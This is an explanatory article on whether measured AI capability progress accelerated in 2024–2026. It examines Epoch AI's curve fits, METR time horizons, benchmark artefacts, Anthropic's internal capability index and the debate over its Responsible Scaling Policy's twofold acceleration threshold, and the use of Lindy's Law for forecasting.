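For the time horizon, these descriptions apply to the logarithm. A straight line therefore means the horizon in minutes grows exponentially, and the exponential curve means its doubling time keeps shrinking. None of the smooth curves can level off, because Epoch AI constrained them to be straight or to bend upwards. The study could therefore distinguish steady progress from acceleration, but it did not test a sigmoid.

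To compare the curves, Epoch AI used expanding-window validation. It fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff, forecast everything after that, then added one more observation and repeated. The first cutoff was January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. The main score was the root mean square error on models released within six months of the cutoff. Epoch AI chose this window in advance, as a compromise between forecasting a useful distance ahead and having enough data. It also calculated errors for the next point alone and for three, nine and twelve months. Then it dropped observations one at a time, or in blocks for daily data, to see whether another curve would score better than the original winner. Any curve that did so in at least 5% of these trials was also counted among the best performers.

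The reasoning split did best across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index combined. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But on each measure, several other accelerating curves did about as well, so the study is much stronger evidence for an acceleration than for any particular shape or rate.

The validation protects against overfitting because the curves were fitted only to past data, but the decision to give reasoning models their own line was made in hindsight. Nobody fitting a curve to the ECI in June 2024 would have known to do that. The three measures also overlap, since several of the mathematics benchmarks count towards the ECI.

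A single straight line did best on WeirdML. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that companies have not focused on in reinforcement learning. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a real bend.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* converts WeirdML results into time horizons and finds a doubling time of about five months from June 2023 to February 2026. Whether the trend appears to change slope depends heavily on where the data are split. With the split at Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the doubling time hardly changes, from 5.3 months before to 4.6 after. With the split at o1-preview three months later, it lengthens from 3.8 months to 6.5, an apparent slowdown. The results differ because the horizon jumped from 1.9 hours for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to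 6.2 hours for o1-preview, and this jump falls in the later period under the first split but in the earlier period under the second.

A bend can appear in one measure and not in another, even when both come from the same runs. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had 20 AI models design machine-learning experiments on eight research problems, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. They compared each model with human experts in two ways. The compute multiplier is 2 if the model needs half as much computing time as the expert to reach the same score. The performance multiplier compares the final scores and ignores the time taken. For the best models at each date, the compute multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). The performance multiplier doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of acceleration. A likely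 reason is that extra experiments add little late in a run, so a model that finishes slightly ahead of the expert may have passed the expert's final score many hours earlier. Jaffe and Sherburn report both results, but a reader who saw a chart of only one would not know that the acceleration depends on the measure.

### Release frequency and the choice of models

A trend line can also bend because companies change how often they release models. Suppose the best model inside the companies improves by 10 points a year, and they release it every January through 2024, then every month. The best public model's average lag behind the best internal one falls from six months to about two weeks. Its average score over the year therefore rises by 10 points from 2022 to 2023, 14.6 points from 2023 to 2024, and 10 points again the year after. The extra 4.6 points come entirely from the change in release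 schedule.

Fitting a line to the releases themselves avoids this lag but gives more weight to periods with many releases, because each release counts as one point. Epoch AI addresses both problems by interpolating a score for every day along a straight line from each record-setting model to the next. In the example, the interpolated score rises by 10 points every year. But interpolation turns a dozen releases into hundreds of daily values that contain no new information, so ordinary error estimates would be far too small. Epoch AI therefore dropped whole blocks of days, a tenth of the data at a time, when it tested the stability of its daily results.

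Interpolation can't remove the effect of luck. A frontier model is one that beat every earlier score, so models with lucky scores are more likely to be included. If five equally good models each have a typical error of 1 point, the highest of the five scores will be about 1.2 points too high on average. When companies release more models, a lucky score is more likely to set the frontier.

Epoch AI therefore also ran its analysis on the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The other three sets were the record-setting models alone, the best score available each day, and the interpolated daily scores. The main conclusions were the same for all four sets, so release frequency is unlikely to explain the whole bend.

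The choice of models matters more to the claim that reasoning models caused the acceleration. In an update with data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the ECI frontier had risen by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models. When the first reasoning models came out, their trend line was already 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, or about nine months of progress at the slower rate. The reasoning line is based on 13 models and the non-reasoning line on 10.

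Nine of those 10 non-reasoning models came out between February 2024 and February 2025. The other, GPT-4, came out in March 2023, and for almost a year no new model beat it by more than a fraction of a point. A line fitted to only the nine later models rises by about 11 points a year. The figure of 6 therefore averages a nearly flat year and a fast one, which began more than six months before the first reasoning model. Reasoning models still improved somewhat faster than 11 points a year, and they had the initial jump. But the best non-reasoning models also sped up, so either something other than reasoning contributed to the acceleration or the measurements are wrong.

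### Explanations based on the models

Epoch AI uses "reasoning" as a label for several changes that arrived within a few months of each other. Companies began to use more reinforcement learning, give models more compute for answering, and train them to write long chains of thought. Ge and colleagues also credit reasoning with much of the improvement of the past two years.

If that is right, the faster pace may not last. Kwa and colleagues suggested that training models to act as agents could have given a one-time boost by producing the easiest gains first, although they thought such training was more likely to keep the trend faster. A more pessimistic comment on the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* describes the 80% time horizon as stagnating after GPT-4, rising quickly while reinforcement learning was cheap to scale up, and returning to its old slope after o3.

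The ECI shows only a little of that slowdown. In Epoch AI's data, the frontier rose about 18 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to o3 in April 2025, and about 13 points a year from o3 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The later rate is still about twice the non-reasoning line's 6 points a year.

The three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

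### Lewis's explanation based on the tests

Lewis accepts that the charts bend but suspects that the tests changed at the same time as the models. Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, mostly for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. In the ECI, benchmarks released since then have on average about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones, or about twice without the penalty on extreme values.

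More discriminating benchmarks alone should not change the slope of the ECI, because the index estimates each benchmark's discrimination and adjusts for it. But the index also assumes that all benchmarks measure the same ability. If the newer ones lean towards reasoning, the ability that the index measures shifts towards reasoning partway along the chart, and models that are especially good at reasoning get higher scores as a result. The index can represent this shift only as higher capability in the new models and higher discrimination in the new benchmarks. Lewis found this pattern, but it is weak evidence of such a shift, because new benchmarks would also have higher discrimination if they simply covered a narrower range of difficulty.

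METR gives every model the same tasks, so Lewis needs a different explanation there. The suite combines 66 short tasks, which take people 1 to 30 seconds, with longer ones that take about a minute or more. Longer tasks usually involve many steps, and an error in any step can spoil the result. If a model's success rate on a single step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a task of ten such steps rises from 35% to 60%. Scores on the longer tasks should therefore differ more between models, and steady improvement would look like acceleration as models progress from the short tasks to the long ones. On Lewis's chart of raw scores, progress speeds up at around 25%, roughly the point where models have completed the short tasks.

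Several results suggest that the join is real. Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in success rates between the two groups of tasks. When they left out the short tasks, horizons grew about 20% faster in 2023 to 2025 than the full suite showed for 2019 to 2025. *How to game the METR plot* points out that success rates fall linearly with the logarithm of task length only for tasks shorter than a minute. Lewis's idea also fits the odd result, described earlier, that giving Opus 4.6 a perfect record on short tasks lowered its time horizon.

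The timing, however, does not fit a bend in 2024. In the METR results that Epoch AI lists, GPT-3.5 has an average score of 21% and the first GPT-4 has 36%, so the frontier had passed the 25% mark by March 2023, a year before the estimated breakpoint. It then stayed between 35% and 40% until Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 48% in June 2024. The join can help explain why a line that starts with GPT-2 is shallower than one that starts with GPT-4, but when the pace changed in 2024, the frontier was already well inside the range of the longer tasks.

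The acceleration was already present with METR's old tasks, but its measured size depends on the mix of longer tasks. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, the doubling time for models released since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, while the doubling time for the whole period stayed at about 196 days. Estimated growth since 2024 therefore rose from 1.8 times the long-run rate to 2.2 times, partly because the estimates for recent models such as GPT-5 rose.

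### How to tell the two explanations apart

Epoch AI's checks mostly address other problems. Held-out forecasts guard against overfitting, but they would not reveal a measuring scale that stretches at the same time for every model, because forecasts on such a scale can still be accurate. The four sets of models guard against the effects of release frequency, but they would not reveal the stretching either.

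The agreement between measures is stronger evidence of an acceleration, but Lewis offers another explanation for each measure. In the mathematics index, the only benchmark from before 2024 discriminates 30% to 40% less sharply than the others, so the same distortion could occur there. WeirdML is one benchmark with low discrimination, which would explain why it is the only measure without a bend. The missing bend would be equally expected if reinforcement learning had not helped with WeirdML's tasks.

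Ho and colleagues ruled out a simpler explanation for the acceleration, that companies had begun to train for the benchmarks they advertise. They scored models separately on benchmarks that companies publicise and benchmarks they don't. Scores were only 0.12 units higher on the publicised ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The acceleration they estimated adds almost three times as much every year. But the comparison used only benchmarks from 2024 onwards, so it can't show whether those benchmarks differ from older ones in the way Lewis describes.

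Researchers could test this directly by running models from both sides of the breakpoint on the same benchmarks. They would do this first with benchmarks published before 2024 that recent models have not yet mastered, and then with newer ones. If the bend appeared only on the newer benchmarks, Lewis would probably be right about the ECI. If it appeared on both sets, model progress must have accelerated. This would be hard to do because recent models have mastered most of the older benchmarks and companies have withdrawn many of the older models. Such withdrawals kept METR from rerunning some of its early models on the new suite.

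Even this test could mislead if the older benchmarks contained little reasoning, because a real gain in reasoning would then show up only on the newer ones. A better test would also match the benchmarks by subject and select questions with similar discrimination across the whole range of difficulty. The test is easier for METR's data because the results for individual tasks are public. One could fit the short and long tasks with separate slopes, use only models from GPT-4 onwards, and see whether the line still bends in 2024.

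## One company's slope: the 2026 dispute over acceleration at Anthropic

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that only selected partners could use it. Its system card, which describes the model's tests and risks, introduced a measure of whether Anthropic's progress was speeding up. The result ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier pace, depending on the breakpoint. METR spent eleven weeks at the company that autumn and estimated that the pace had about doubled. Since then people have argued mostly about the cause, and the argument has practical consequences because Anthropic's safety rules contain a threshold at a factor of two.

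### Two breakpoints before Claude Mythos Preview

The AECI uses the same equation as the ECI. Anthropic combined Epoch AI's public scores with its own, which gave it about 300 models, mostly from the public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models have scores on both public and internal benchmarks, so the two sets of data are only weakly linked, and Anthropic warns against comparing AECI scores directly with public ECI scores.

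To test for acceleration, Anthropic fitted a line with one change of slope to only those models that had beaten all its earlier ones. It then divided the later slope by the earlier one. Epoch AI had used a computer search to find the best breakpoint, but Anthropic tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint. The table gives the lowest and highest results, with slopes in AECI points per year.

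| Breakpoint | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio | Time from breakpoint to Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | 134 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 | 61 days |

The early slopes are nearly identical, so the difference comes from the late ones. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, the late slope depends on two models released 61 days apart, and every point of error in Mythos Preview's score changes it by about 6 points a year. If the pace had never changed and each score had a typical error of 2 points, a slope measured over those 61 days would typically be off by 17 points a year, more than the true slope. The ratio would come out above two or below zero about one time in three. Over 134 days, the slope would typically be off by about 8 points a year.

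The announcement date affects the slope as much as the score does. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the late slope would have been about 45 points a year and the ratio 2.9.

Anthropic introduced the slope ratio with the model that seemed to break the trend, and a breakpoint placed just before an unusually high score always gives a steep late segment. The company tried to guard against this by recalculating the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break at its release. It gave no figures from that check, but it wrote that it didn't know whether the new slope would last.

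Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, came out nine days later. Its system card put it 1.0 point above the line through Anthropic's earlier models, and Mythos Preview 5.8 points above. At the line's slope of 13.6 points a year, Opus 4.7 was less than a month ahead of the trend and Mythos Preview about five months. But Opus 4.7 had no effect on the slope ratio, because it scored lower than Mythos Preview and the test counts only record-setting models. The test therefore excluded the first new evidence on whether the break would last. The early slope had also fallen from 15.7 to 13.6, although both versions of the line end at Opus 4.6. That change alone would raise any slope ratio by 15%.

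In June, Claude Mythos 5 got the highest AECI so far and was still on the long-run line. By autumn, however, Anthropic's trend since October 2025 was rising by about 29 points a year on METR's later chart of AECI scores, which the LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026) redrew in *dprkay's Shortform*. That is almost exactly the slope of 28.8 that the breakpoint at Opus 4.5 had given in April. Between April and the end of October, that slope would have added 16 points, while a slope of 67.4 would have added 38. The longer late segment gave by far the better forecast, though some of that was luck, since it contained only three models.

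### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the evaluators did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

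METR compared the pace since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

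The 95% interval is calculated with the method of analysis held fixed. The second row shows how the ratio changes when the method varies. Some choices of method lower it to 1.1, which is well below the interval and close to no acceleration.

METR offered two readings of the 1.4 figure. One is that the AECI understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models. Part of the company's later rise on the index would then reflect abilities those models already had, and 1.9 would be too high. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so benchmark comparisons understate its progress. METR's published figures don't show which is right.

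Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could speed up other developers. Readers can still debate the AECI chart, but they have to take METR's judgement on trust. That judgement deserves some weight, since METR saw far more than anyone else outside the company and had the right to disclose how much Anthropic had redacted. But METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an outsider who saw all of it might not reach the same number.

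### What "twice as fast" assumes

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), based on an Associated Press report, reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The finding was that Anthropic's models had gained AECI points 1.9 times as fast as before on well-specified tasks. The article's wording could be misread as meaning twice as many models, or models that are twice as good.

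Such a ratio needs equal intervals, though not a true zero, because the two slopes come from different parts of the scale. The models of 2024 and early 2025 scored in the lower part, and later models scored in the upper part. If each point in the upper part represented three quarters as much capability as a point in the lower part, the true speed-up would be a factor of 1.4.

The upper part is also the hardest to calibrate. Most of the benchmarks in the AECI were already too easy for Mythos Preview in April, and METR warned in November that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated. When a model gets nearly everything right, its position on the index depends on the far end of the logistic curve, where a rise from 95% to 98% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 72%. A few badly written questions can then move the index as much as a real advance would.

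The time horizon would give another answer. If it doubles every four months, it gains twice as many minutes in each four-month period as in the one before. Measured in minutes, progress would double in speed three times a year with no change in the growth rate. A rule that takes effect when progress is "twice as fast" therefore means little unless it specifies the axis.

### The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy

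Anthropic has such a rule in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company must take as its models become more capable. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version in force since July 2026. The threshold for "dramatic acceleration" has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to be advancing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and the speed-up must plausibly come from AI automating that research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

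In April, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not reached the threshold then in force. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reached the same conclusion about that model in July. In August, Anthropic's public risk report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

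METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks it already has.

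An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to show whether the true value is above or below 2.0. The wording of the rule matters at least as much as the exact estimate. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. The rule would not yet apply if it required AI by itself to double the pace. Cotra reads it as requiring a doubled pace with AI as a plausible main cause, in which case it might well apply.

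The baseline is also disputed. METR measured it from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much. If coding assistants had already sped up Anthropic's research in 2025, METR's baseline is too fast and its ratio too low. METR also considers the opposite possibility, that Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow.

### A jump to a larger model

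Mythos Preview's larger size could explain its result without any lasting acceleration. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written in spring 2026, notes that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times as large. A company that moves to a larger size early gets some of its future progress sooner, but it can't repeat that jump every two months. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, interpreted the result for Opus 4.7 in the same way. Opus 4.7 was the usual size and almost exactly on the old line, so the gap between that line and Mythos Preview was roughly the effect of the extra size.

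The bent lines that Anthropic fitted can't represent this, because their two segments have to meet. A one-off jump of *J* points needs another term:

y = a + bt + c · max(0, t − T) + J · [t ≥ T]

The last bracket is 0 before the breakpoint *T* and 1 from then on. If the jump accounts for the whole change, *c* is zero and the line continues at its old slope from a higher starting point.

Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this reading was reasonable based on the public models alone. METR's chart added models that Anthropic had kept for internal use, and these rise too quickly to fit the old slope. Mowshowitz notes that they also raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7, in a recent system card, to 1.9.

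A jump can still explain part of the rise. When the commenter dprkay redrew METR's chart with an AI model's help and added a jump at Mythos, the best match also had a steeper slope, at 1.63 times the earlier pace. The figure was 1.69 when the new slope started ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for the model to affect research. The redrawn lines are no substitute for a proper fit, and dprkay acknowledges that the error bars are wide enough for the whole pattern to be noise. But the lines show that METR's figure would probably be lower if its fit allowed for a jump.

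The answer also depends on which models are grouped into one trend line. Dprkay fitted a line to the Opus models alone and got a slope of 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. These slopes can't both continue for long, because the smaller Opus models would overtake the larger Mythos models. Dprkay suspects that the Opus models have been catching up through distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output. If so, some of the Opus line's steepness is temporary.

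METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. That is hard to reconcile with a jump in model size, since a larger model normally takes more compute to train. Both could be true, dprkay suggests, if Mythos Preview used about as much compute as the long-run trend predicted, while Opus 4.7 used much less.

### Two companies, two dates

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, responded to METR's assessment in November 2026 by separating the public ECI by company. In this breakdown, the 2024 bend in the industry's frontier comes from OpenAI, whose pace roughly doubled when it introduced reasoning models. Because OpenAI's models led the field at the time, the frontier's pace doubled too. Anthropic's pace shows no increase in 2024 but also doubles, approximately, in late 2025, and this is visible without the AECI or any internal models.

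Each company sped up once, but the frontier did not speed up twice, and it is not now moving at four times its original pace. This leads nostalgebraist to ask whether the second bend might be a repeat of the first, with Anthropic getting its gains from large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI. People tend to credit the first bend to reasoning models and the second to AI systems that help with research.

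Suppose company A's rate of improvement rises from 8 to 16 points a year in late 2024, and company B's rises from 9 to 18 in late 2025. The frontier is the higher of the two companies' scores at any given time. Its rate rises from 8 to 16 with company A, then from 16 to only 18 when B eventually overtakes. Someone who tracked only B would report a doubling in late 2025, but there would be almost no change at the frontier.

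Public data fit this fairly well. Epoch AI describes the frontier's advance since September 2024 as linear, at 14 points a year, and it shows no second doubling. METR's ratio also drops from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes other developers.

Anthropic's earlier pace is harder to explain on this reading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points on the public ECI by definition, and Opus 4.5, from November 2025, has 150. That is 14 points a year, the same as the whole frontier after its bend. So Anthropic seems to have been moving at the frontier's faster pace well before late 2025, and it had been selling a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, since February of that year. If reinforcement learning explains the later doubling, Anthropic must have used much more of it. Two models are too few for a reliable trend line, though, and Opus 4.5 may already belong to the later, faster period.

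A late gain from reinforcement learning would leave Anthropic on a steeper but straight line, whereas if AI keeps speeding up research, the line could become steeper still. One year of scores with wide error bars can't distinguish between these two explanations.

### When steady trends add up to a curve

Combining companies' figures can also create an acceleration that no single company experienced. In the spring, Todd collected the revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic as a measure of AI progress that is hard to game. Their combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in the first months of 2026. On a log axis, the line curves upwards. Yet throughout this period OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold.

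If two quantities *x* and *y* grow at constant rates *a* and *b*, their total grows at the rate

(ax + by) / (x + y),

which is an average of the two rates, weighted by size. The faster-growing quantity makes up more and more of the total, so the average moves towards the faster rate. If *s* is the faster one's share, the total's growth rate rises at a speed of s(1 − s)(b − a)². This can never be negative, so the sum of two different exponentials always bends upwards on a log axis. It bends most sharply when the two are the same size.

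Here is an invented case, in which one company triples its revenue every year and the other multiplies it by ten:

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company growing 3-fold | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 |
| Company growing 10-fold | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 110 | 400 | 1,900 | 12,700 |
| Growth of the total | | 3.6-fold | 4.8-fold | 6.7-fold |

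The last row resembles Todd's figures of 3.2, 4.7 and 8, so much of the apparent acceleration comes from Anthropic's growing share. But the real figures rise faster than the invented ones. Anthropic did speed up in early 2026, when its revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81-fold, a pace Todd thought it could not sustain.

Todd's question for the rest of 2026 was what would happen once Anthropic made up most of the total. If Anthropic kept growing tenfold, the whole industry would have sped up. If it had been growing quickly mainly by taking customers from OpenAI, its growth would fall towards the industry's old rate, and the curve would straighten or even bend down. The total doesn't show in advance which of these will happen.

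### How much did AI help?

In April, Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not caused the bend at Mythos Preview. The company interviewed the people involved and traced the gains it could identify to human research, done without much help from the models of the time. Any AI help would have come from those earlier models, since Mythos Preview could not speed up its own development. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI, but Anthropic calculated that this would raise the overall pace of progress by less than a factor of two. The company also followed up early reports of major discoveries by the model and found that its contributions were real but smaller than people had first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified.

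The first reason is the strongest. It was also the hardest for Anthropic to support publicly, because the company considered the research details too sensitive to publish.

The third depends on how researchers' productivity translates into progress. Cotra sets out a simple version. Capability depends on effective compute, so if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic efficiency has to make up the whole of the increase. For the overall pace to double, efficiency must therefore grow faster by a factor of

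2 + (ln g / ln h)

where *g* is the yearly growth in compute and *h* the yearly growth in efficiency. With fourfold growth in compute and sixfold growth in efficiency, the factor is 2.8. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress in algorithms rises with the square root of the work done, so multiplying progress by 2 to 3 takes 4 to 9 times as much work. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and Cotra guesses that the uplift needed today is about tenfold. Anthropic's staff were by then informally reporting an uplift of about twelvefold.

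Others convert researchers' productivity gains into overall progress differently. Anthropic estimated in April that doubling the overall pace would take roughly a fortyfold uplift, ten times the fourfold one it observed. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt calculated that a genuine fourfold speed-up of researchers' work would make progress 1.75 times faster, but doubted that the speed-up was close to fourfold. Todd reports that Greenblatt's estimate was 1.6-fold, which would raise the overall pace by about a fifth. Todd also points to a METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. Until someone measures these conversions, a staff survey can support very different conclusions about the pace of progress.

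METR's view in November was more favourable to the AI explanation. It thought that other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the faster pace a year later. It called the 80% figure substantially uncertain, and Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. AI systems could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on their own.

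If METR is right, the straight line after October 2025 has at least two causes, with AI taking over as the first boost faded. The AECI chart would look the same if there had been only one cause throughout. Some of Anthropic's researchers also disagreed about the cause. According to dprkay, two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring as a major factor, and another preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted except for the words "non-AI factor".

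### Google DeepMind's steady index

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own progress in October 2026, the technology outlet Decrypt reported. AI was writing most of the company's production code, but DeepMind's internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate, and the company saw no significant speed-up.

DeepMind's index and the AECI combine different tests, so their slopes aren't directly comparable. But the two companies' findings do show that heavy use of AI for coding doesn't automatically bend a company's capability trend, at least not immediately. They also fit nostalgebraist's observation that companies speed up at different times.

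A steady index doesn't rule out a large contribution from AI, though. If each improvement takes more work than the last, as Cotra assumes, the line would eventually flatten at a company whose researchers got no faster, so growing help from AI could be keeping it straight.

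## Extending a straight line into the future

Google DeepMind reported that its internal index has risen steadily. It is easy to forecast from an index like this by extending the line at the same slope and reading off its value at a later date. The usual argument for doing so has three premises.

1. Some measure of AI capability has followed a straight line for years, through several changes of method and of leading company.
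2. People who predicted that the line would bend have usually done worse than people who extended it.
3. Nobody has a well-supported reason to expect a bend before the date in question.
4. So the line's height at that date is the best forecast available.

A forecast about jobs, science or danger also requires knowing what an AI system can do at a given point on the line.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Aschenbrenner extended the trend in effective compute, estimating that it was growing about tenfold a year, with more computing power and better algorithms each contributing about half an order of magnitude. Aschenbrenner also expected further gains from turning chatbots into agents. By Aschenbrenner's reckoning, models had gone from roughly the level of a preschooler to that of a bright high-school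 student in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Aschenbrenner expected another jump of that size by 2027, and argued that human-level AI by then was plausible to anyone who believed in straight lines on a graph. The school comparison, which links the height of the line to ability, is by far the weakest part of the argument because it rests on two informal judgements on a scale with no units.

Joel Becker, who works at METR, defends a looser version in *Straight lines on graphs* (2026). Becker writes that most believers were suspicious at first and changed their minds because the lines kept proving more accurate than their own guesses. That is the second premise, but the post gives no tally of forecasts to support it, and Becker calls it mostly illustrative. More specifically, Becker proposes that AI improves at a similar rate in different fields, with time horizons doubling every three to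 seven months, even if its current level differs greatly between them. If AI's time horizon for some office work were 32 times shorter than for software, office work would be five doublings behind, or 15 to 35 months.

Becker doubts that reinforcement learning caused the 2024 bend in the trend. The tasks that METR can score easily are increasingly ones that companies can easily train on, so the chart may cover a shrinking share of work. Some of the harder tasks also let the AI check its score any number of times, and with only about 20 useful data points, it is hard to rule out luck. If the speed-up is real, Becker would separate a general pace, doubling every six months or so, from extra progress in the fields that companies target. A forecaster who agrees should extend the steep line for software and AI research, and a shallower one for everything else.

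### Forecasters who expected a bend too soon

Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) supports the second premise with cases from outside AI. The United Nations has repeatedly projected that declines in countries' birth rates would soon ease, but the rates have kept falling at much the same pace. A chart by A. E. Hoekstra shows that successive editions of the International Energy Agency's yearly *World Energy Outlook* predicted that new solar installations would level off, while actual installations kept growing. Alexander's main example is the sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data. Alexander argues that every exponential ends eventually, but that there is no reason for it to end just when somebody is analysing it.

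These cases show that experts can make the same mistake for years, but not how common the mistake is, because Alexander chose them for being mistakes. A count of failed predictions is also misleading. Someone who predicts every year that a 20-year trend is about to end will be wrong 19 times and right once, and any long trend would produce a similar record, even if it ended tomorrow.

The essay itself includes a counterexample, the airspeed record. The record rose through three or four generations of engine, each replaced by a better one after it hit a limit. It then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

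### How long should a trend of unknown cause last?

For a trend whose causes nobody understands, Alexander suggests defaulting to Lindy's Law, which is to expect the trend to last about as long again as it already has. Alexander illustrates this with two geysers, each with a sign giving the time of its last eruption. You might expect the one that erupted ten minutes ago to erupt in the next hour, but not the one that last erupted 100,000 years ago.

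The rule follows from one assumption, that you have come across the trend at a random moment in its life. Let *a* be its age and *T* its total length. The fraction a/T is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The trend lasts more than *r* further years if a/T is smaller than a/(a + r), so

P(more than r further years) = a / (a + r).

Setting *r* equal to *a* gives 50%. Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, so it was seven years old in 2026. The median forecast is therefore seven more years, and the chance of an end within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%, the figure in the essay. Alexander also calls seven years the average, but the average under this formula is infinite because a few trends last enormously long.

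The range around that median is very wide. There is a 50% chance that the trend lasts between 2.3 and 21 more years, and the 95% interval runs from about two months to 273 years.

The result also depends on what counts as the trend. Alexander applies the rule to the time since the trend last changed shape, and Epoch AI's best-fitting breakpoint for the ECI was April 2024. The current slope was therefore about two years old in spring 2026, which gives a 50% chance that it would change within another two years. This is the relevant figure for a forecaster who extends the current slope, while the 22% figure is the chance of an end to the rapid progress since 2019.

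OpenAI's pretraining losses provide a small test of the rule. In the fit by Cotra and Denain, the loss fell slowly from 2022 until February 2026 and about seven times as fast afterwards. Someone who applied the rule early in 2024, about halfway through the slow period, would have been roughly right. Someone who applied it in January 2026 would have expected the slow trend to last another three or four years, but it ended the next month. The rule also can't be used to predict whether a trend will end in a speed-up, as this one did, or a slowdown.

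For every trend, the rule's forecast is too short in the first half of the trend's life and too long in the second half, and it is longest on the last day. The rule is a sensible way to bet on many unfamiliar trends at once, but it doesn't indicate when any particular one will end. It also depends on observing the trend at a random moment, which is doubtful because people tend to examine a trend just after a surprising result.

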